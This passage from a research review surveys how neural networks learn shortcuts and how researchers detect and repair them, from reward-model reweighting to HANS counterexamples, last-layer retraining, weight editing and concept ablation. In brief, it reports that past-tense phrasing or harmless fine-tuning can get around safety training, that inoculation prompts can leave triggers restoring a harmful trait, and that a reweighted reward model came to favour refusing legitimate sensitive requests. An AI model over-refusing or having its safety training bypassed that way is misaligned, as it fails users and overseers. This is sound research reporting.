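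| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three properties | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen properties | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three properties, accuracy on Hard rose by 14 points and overall accuracy barely changed. The weights depended on more than length. When Wang and colleagues set the weights by length alone, they overshot the target and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

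The averages hide large differences between kinds of prompt. A simple measure of the preference for style is accuracy on Easy minus accuracy on Hard, which the published figures give for the first version:

| Kind of prompt | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Requests the model should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 |
| Sensitive requests the model should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 |

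The shortcut disappeared for chat, stayed the same for code and reversed for sensitive requests that deserve an answer. On those requests, accuracy on Easy fell from 96% to 52%, so the model often preferred a short refusal to a full answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a small group of training pairs whose worse response was a short refusal, and confirmed it with an ablation. The better response in such pairs is usually longer, so a correction against length tends to favor the refusal.

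The same weights, without being recalculated, also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model with 8 billion. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just one network.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and α, so neither test was fully independent. The properties were also losses on test examples, not properties of components. In effect, the method combined Bayesian influence functions for many test examples. Its success shows that one can usefully predict which data will change a large model's outputs, but it is weaker evidence that one can choose the model's internal structure.

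### Percolation and colliding grains

The distribution of physical data often has a natural setting that researchers can vary. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied percolation on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. Each square is occupied with probability h, and they kept only grids with a connected path of occupied squares from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict the squares one by one, on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6.

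Most squares have little to do with whether a path exists, so the researchers also measured the loss at critical squares alone. A square is critical if, given the squares already filled in, it must be occupied for a path to be possible. The susceptibility of this loss to h was positive everywhere and larger for small h. They took this to mean that a network would learn to form paths more easily from grids with small h.

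To test this, they retrained the network with either more small-h grids or more large-h grids, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster in the grids it generated. The networks learned faster with more small-h grids and more slowly with more large-h grids. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly. Comparing gradient directions, which is much simpler than computing a susceptibility, showed a partly similar pattern.

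The second system was a box of colliding grains, and the network had to predict their state a short time later. This system has no natural setting to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues added one, h, by multiplying the weight of each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all collisions. With h = 0.1, a state with a force of 2 counts 1.22 times as much as one without collisions.

The attention heads' susceptibility to this shift was positive early in training, when more collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative at about the time the network's errors on colliding grains fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network did not show this change. The result suggests that susceptibilities can track when a network learns to handle collisions, but the researchers did not retrain the network to test a prediction or systematically test how much the results depend on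 the sampling settings.

### How far can one trust the predictions?

Susceptibilities describe the effects of infinitely small changes to the data, but useful changes are large. In the bracket experiment, the change worked through an unexpected mechanism. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues had to train repeatedly to find a good target and strength. They also point out that a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of χ†, and they did not try the standard remedy. At present, the calculation is better for choosing which examples to change than for predicting how large the effect will be.

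More fundamentally, the theory describes random samples of a network's weights, not the path that gradient descent takes. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between the two is a hypothesis with some support. They also measured susceptibilities on trained networks but applied the new data weights from the start of training, when the network's own weights are completely different.

One could check the hypothesis by disturbing a network's training and watching what happens as training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, did this with small transformers that learned addition modulo 97. At each of 114 points in various training runs, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the test loss with that of an undisturbed copy, repeating each test three times with different random batches.

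After 500 steps, differences between the starting points accounted for 93% of the variance in the response and the random batches for 7%, so one could hope to predict the response. After 2,000 steps, the starting points' share had fallen to 53%, so predictions over longer periods would be harder.

Truong then took fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict which points would respond more strongly. They did not clearly help find points in different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matches by 16%, but shuffled measurements did at least as well in 30 of 100 control trials.

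Truong changed the weight decay instead of the data and did not test susceptibilities, so the result is only indirect evidence against susceptibilities. The result does show that a measurement can predict responses in one run without being comparable across runs. The reward-model weights worked for several models, which is evidence that they can transfer between models, at least for that task.

A further concern is that most of the experiments used small networks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used ablation and related methods to find a circuit that closes brackets, then measured how tightly the task constrained each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

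Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. Restricting the samples strongly enough to preserve the predictions made the estimate depend almost entirely on the restriction. They therefore used smaller, controlled changes to the weights.

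With these, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. Most of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared, since replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median over all components still gave 0.50. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the local learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. But for components of the bracket circuit, changes in this count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the effect of removing them. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger in directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count.

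At the end of training, an estimate of the coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did on the artificial bracket strings (correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers had not looked for a circuit in natural text, so the model may use different components there. Even so, an estimate made on artificial strings does not reliably predict the ranking in natural text.

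## How can an unwanted regularity be replaced on purpose?

Once researchers have found a shortcut, they can try to replace it by changing the training data, the training procedure, the weights or the activations. As early as 1993, Towell and Shavlik wrote rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the revised rules.

For example, we can write the rule "if A and B, then C" into a single neuron by giving it a weight of 4 for each condition and a bias of −6. The sum is 2 when both conditions hold and at most −2 otherwise, so the neuron is active only when both hold. If training raises the bias to −2, one condition is enough to activate the neuron, and the rule becomes "if A or B, then C". Networks now usually start from random weights, so researchers first have to find the rule they want to revise.

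### Adding counterexamples to the data

In natural language inference, a network classifies whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. It would then wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" also implies "The actor paid the judge".

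*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a reason to suspect that networks learn this word-overlap shortcut from MNLI, a standard training set. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right in 89% of the cases it covers, although these are only 0.6% of the 392,702 examples. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them with a second shortcut about negation.

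To diagnose the shortcut, they built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. The second sentence always uses only words from the first, but the inference is valid in just half of the templates. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 84% of ordinary test examples right. On the three parts of HANS, it accepted 95% to 99% of the valid inferences but rejected only 4% to 16% of the invalid ones. People recruited online did about equally well on both kinds (75% and 77%), so the difficulty of the examples alone doesn't explain BERT's errors.

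McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data and retrained the networks. BERT got nearly everything in HANS right, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). A simpler network that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI. It still accepted most of the invalid inferences that depend on word order, because counterexamples can't teach a network a rule that it has no way to represent.

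BERT might have memorised the templates, so they trained it five more times, leaving out six different templates each time, and tested it on those. Averaging their published figures over all the templates gives:

| | MNLI only | All templates added | Tested templates left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid inferences rejected | 12% | 100% | 56% |
| Valid inferences accepted | 98% | 100% | 73% |

The repair carried over to some new kinds of sentence, but it also made BERT reject valid inferences that it had previously accepted. The results for individual templates were very uneven:

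| Template left out | Correct answer | MNLI only | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | reject | 0% | 100% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | reject | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors" | accept | 100% | 0% |

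In the last case, the training data still contained invalid inferences from passive sentences, and BERT probably replaced one shortcut with another by learning to reject every inference from a passive sentence.

The repair also helped on another group's test set of comparisons, such as which of two animals is nastier. BERT's correct rejections there rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The counterexamples therefore need to vary in every respect that the new rule should ignore. Researchers can also use susceptibilities to choose examples, but calculating them takes much more work than writing templates.

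### Retraining the last layer

Sometimes a network already computes the feature that the right rule needs but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures.

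A network trained on such pictures was 73.8% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7% on the worse of the two kinds of bird. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94% on the grey pictures, compared with 38.4% on its worst combination of ordinary ones. These networks could recognise the birds, but the background often changed their answers.

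The last layer of such a network adds up weighted features. Let b be 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a land bird, and let g be 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the network answers "waterbird" whenever

b + 1.5g

is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is wrong. If we retrain the last layer on pictures in which all four combinations are equally common, the background no longer helps to predict the bird, and the weight of g falls towards zero. The score for the same picture is then about 1. The layers that compute b and g stay the same.

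Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. They did this for four datasets:

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour in portraits: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
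| MNLI: words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments: groups of people mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the repair raised accuracy on the worst group by 18 points but lowered it by an estimated 4 to 5 points on pictures with matching backgrounds, which the shortcut had handled correctly. The estimate comes from the mean accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. Pictures with matching backgrounds make up 95% of that mean, so whatever the exact accuracy on the other 5%, accuracy on matching pictures must have fallen from between 98% and 99.3% to about 94%.

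Whether the repair is an improvement depends on where people use the network. If all mismatched pictures are as hard as the worst group, the repaired network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 22% of the pictures are mismatched. Below that share, the network that uses the shortcut makes fewer mistakes overall, but they fall mainly on one group.

The method also needs a balanced set of examples labeled for the shortcut feature, and the network must already have learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. They could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features when the digit always matched it in training, but they could when 1% of the training images broke the match. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) replied in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to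 Spurious Correlations?*, where they applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise accuracy for the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

### Penalising reliance on a marked feature

If a person can mark the part of an input that should not matter, the training loss can include a penalty for depending on it. For an image x, let M be a mask that is 1 on the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let ∇f be the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each pixel. One such penalty is

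|∇f|·M / (‖∇f‖ ‖M‖),

where the vertical bars around ∇f make every slope positive. It is zero if small changes to the marked pixels have no effect.

For example, if a network with output f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data where x₁ always equals x₂, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, not the individual weights. Marking x₂ gives M = (0, 1), so weights of 3 and 4 have a penalty of 4/5 = 0.8. Weights of 7 and 0 fit the data equally well and have no penalty, so training with the penalty favours them.

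However, the slopes describe only small changes. If a network's output jumps when a marked feature passes 0.5 and is flat on both sides, its slope is zero at 0 and at 1, so it would incur no penalty while still relying on the feature.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combined such penalties with a search for shortcuts, in a cycle of four steps:

1. Find suspicious features, by looking for unusual groups of explanations or by inspecting the image parts that matter most to a neuron.
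2. Collect images with the feature, fit a direction in the activations that separates them from other images, and use it to mark the feature's location.
3. Retrain the network with a correction.
4. Test the network on images with the feature inserted, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

Networks that classify skin lesions relied on plasters, rulers and skin markings. Networks that estimate children's ages from hand X-rays used the letter "L" that radiologists place beside a left hand. The X-rays in the dataset are scaled so that all hands are a similar size, which makes the letter larger beside a younger child's hand, so its size indicates the child's age.

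They also created their own shortcut by adding a piece of text to some training images of one class. The table compares corrected networks with networks given the same extra training but no correction. "Relevance" is the share of the explanation that falls on the unwanted feature. The last row shows results for a different correction, which adds the feature's direction to the activations of all training images so that the feature no longer helps to predict the class.

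| Network and feature | Correction | Relevance | Accuracy, feature inserted | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, plaster | slope penalty | 45.5% to 14.3% | 71.5% to 74.4% | 80.1% to 78.0% |
| VGG-16, text | slope penalty | 76.3% to 12.0% | 19.1% to 32.4% | 86.9% to 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, text | slope penalty | 37.6% to 16.9% | 35.6% to 75.7% | 89.5% to 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, text | added direction | 63.9% to 65.6% | 30.2% to 79.4% | 90.8% to 87.3% |

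The second and last rows show that an explanation is a poor measure of whether a repair worked. In VGG-16, the explanation hardly pointed to the text after the repair, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the images with text. In EfficientNet-B0, the explanation pointed to the text as much as before, but accuracy rose by 49 points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the signal from the text in VGG-16 was too strong to correct in the last layers alone.

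They then removed three shortcuts from VGG-16 one after another, keeping the earlier penalties so that the network would not relearn the shortcuts already removed. After all three rounds, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on images with an inserted skin marking, 3.0 points on those with a plaster and 3.1 points on those with a ruler, while accuracy on the original images fell by only 0.2 points.

Marking features by hand takes experts a lot of time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reduces this time by ranking all images by how far their activations lie along the unwanted direction. Experts check the top images and correct their labels, and the researchers refit the direction. They applied the extended method to four medical datasets and to newer networks, including vision transformers. They also warn that wanted and unwanted features may share a direction. For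 example, a network may represent lesion colours together with natural differences in skin tone, so correcting for one would also affect the other.

### Rewriting a rule in the weights

Someone who knows enough about the rule can calculate a new weight matrix directly. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted a network to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and covered the road with a snow texture. Let k be a chosen layer's input activations for the snowy road, and v its output activations for the original road. The layer's weights are changed so that it turns k into v, and later layers then treat snow as road.

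For a simple layer with weights W, the smallest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k).

For any other activation vector q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) · (k·q)/(k·k).

If k has length 1 and q overlaps with it by 0.3, the output for q receives 30% of the full change. The edit therefore affects other vehicles on snow, as intended, but also photographs of skiing. The actual method adjusts the formula so that directions common in other images change less.

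The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same single image did not help. To check for side effects, Santurkar and colleagues tested the edited model on 246 other images containing snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correctly classified images.

They also edited a network that labelled any object as an iPod if a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was attached to it. Mapping the written word to a blank area corrected all these errors. Fine-tuning corrected many of them, but in some runs the network began to associate the word with the class of the training example, or did worse on real iPods.

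In a larger test with altered objects, such as wooden wheels, the researchers made edits using three examples from one class. These edits often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected. Finding good settings took many more examples, because the researchers chose the layer and other settings by measuring results on a separate set of altered images that included the other classes.

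A designer also has to be sure that the two things should be interchangeable. Santurkar and colleagues note that treating snow as road would be a bad edit for a network that can recognise some classes only by their snow.

### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 as a way to make a model generalise differently from the same data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. Researchers choose directions in the residual stream that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations, both when the model computes its output and when it computes the gradients. For one direction v of length 1, the activations h become

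h − (v·h)v.

After fine-tuning, the model runs normally.

The two-weight model of harmful answers shows why this can work. Its tendency to give a harmful answer is r·b + w·m, where r is the activity of an existing general feature, m is 1 only for medical questions, and b and w start at zero. If we set r to zero during training, b has no effect on the loss and stays at zero, so training has to raise w to 1. When we restore the general feature after training, the tendency on other questions is r·0 = 0. The model has learned the narrow rule from data that would normally teach it a broader one.

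The result is worse if the researchers miss a direction. Suppose there are two general features, each with an activity of 1. If neither is removed, gradient descent gives all three weights a value of 1/3, and the tendency on other questions is 2/3. Removing one reduces this only to 1/2, because training relies more on the other.

Riché and colleagues compared several such methods on data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one case, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly harmful. Using two traits makes the test fairer, because a method that simply prevents learning would score well if they tested only for the unwanted trait.

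Across nine such cases, their version of concept ablation fine-tuning did not achieve the best combinations of keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The margins of error were wide and the results varied a lot between cases, so this is only modest evidence against the method, especially as the group was testing its own alternative.

That alternative does the opposite of ablation. The researchers first train an adapter, a small addition to the weights, that produces the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the task, then discard it. In the two-weight model, this is like adding 1 to the tendency during training. The output then already fits the data, so b and w stay at zero.

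An older method, inoculation prompting, instead uses an instruction to supply the unwanted trait during training, such as telling the model to be harmful. Riché and colleagues found that this often leaves a trigger. Prompts that share words with the instruction, or even negate it, can bring the trait back. Their basic adapter left fewer and weaker triggers but also kept less of the wanted trait.

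### Does it help to know where the mechanism is?

Several of these methods require choosing a layer or direction. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that one should find the mechanism first and then change it there, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching. Researchers add random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

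tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect for those layers would be 0.54.

Next, they used a method called ROME to overwrite each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single MLP. They repeated this at different layers and found that edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

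One weakness of this comparison is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

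*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override the stored version. Tracing shows where information is during normal processing, not where a change would work best. The paper still credits tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other words. The experiments used short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

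In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that its location was right. From a language model's 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to pick 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like good evidence that the probes found the right location.

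But when they used gradient descent to search for the best edit at each location, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. Both worked about as well as training the output weights of all the attention layers. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone, none of which had a high probe accuracy. A flexible enough search can create the effect it is meant to find. Distributed alignment search, for example, found a working direction even in an MLP with random weights.

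The simple edit is a fairer test of what the model already uses, but Wang and Veitch point out a problem with this edit too. The probe and the edit both depend on the same activations, so the edit direction may be mostly noise at a head where the probe does badly. Edits at random heads could then fail because the direction is bad, not because those heads are the wrong place to edit.

Removing a mechanism from a network does not write a new one in its place. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of removal on a language model with 80 layers. Removing one located direction from every layer reduced a behaviour called derailing from 21 to 9 out of 50 runs in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. When a random direction was removed instead, the model derailed in 19 and 23 runs. The directions found in the two halves were similar, with a cosine of 0.82.

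This is good evidence that the located direction matters, but a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually contains almost none of the activation, so removing it changes little. A better control would be another direction along which activations vary just as much.

Overall, finding the right direction seems to help remove a behaviour, but finding the layer where a fact seems to be stored does not help much in overwriting it. Chen and colleagues also saw only a small benefit from using a known circuit to choose which parts of a model to train, and circuits can change as training continues. For now, it is safer to try several locations, including random ones, and compare the results.

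### How should one score a repair?

A repair should work on the targeted inputs, extend to other inputs to which the new rule applies, leave the rest alone, and survive further training. Hase and colleagues give formulas for the first three. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from p to p*, the score for success is

(p* − p)/(1 − p).

The score for reach is the same formula averaged over paraphrases of the prompt. For side effects, they use similar subjects whose answers should not change:

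1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|),

which is 1 if the probability stays the same. Suppose we edit a model so that it places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden:

| Prompt | Probability of "Sweden" before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 0.02 | 0.90 | success 0.90 |
| A paraphrase | 0.02 | 0.51 | reach 0.50 |
| Another Spanish university | 0.02 | 0.26 | side effects 0.76 |

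The edit looks successful on the first score alone, but it achieves only half of the possible improvement on the paraphrase and shifts the model's answer about another university partway toward Sweden.

For a shortcut, researchers can measure accuracy instead of these probabilities. Success is accuracy on new examples where the shortcut fails, and reach is accuracy on kinds of counterexample that the repair did not use. Side effects include any drop in accuracy on inputs where the old rule was right, which an overall average can hide. Researchers need to keep all these test examples separate from the ones they use to choose layers and settings.

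A repair can score well on measures of success without replacing the regularity. Biderman and colleagues describe how the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model still associated "CEO" with white men.

Durability is the least studied of the four. None of the papers on counterexamples, last layers, penalties or rule editing reports whether the repair lasted through further training on other data. There are reasons to doubt that it would. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a language model's safety training, and others in which asking a question in the past tense got around it. Old abilities can also survive fine-tuning even when the model no longer shows them.

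Researchers could measure how durable a repair is with the reverse fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues used to look for hidden abilities. This would mean training the repaired network on ordinary data in which the shortcut works again, and comparing how quickly the shortcut returns with how quickly a similar new network learns it.
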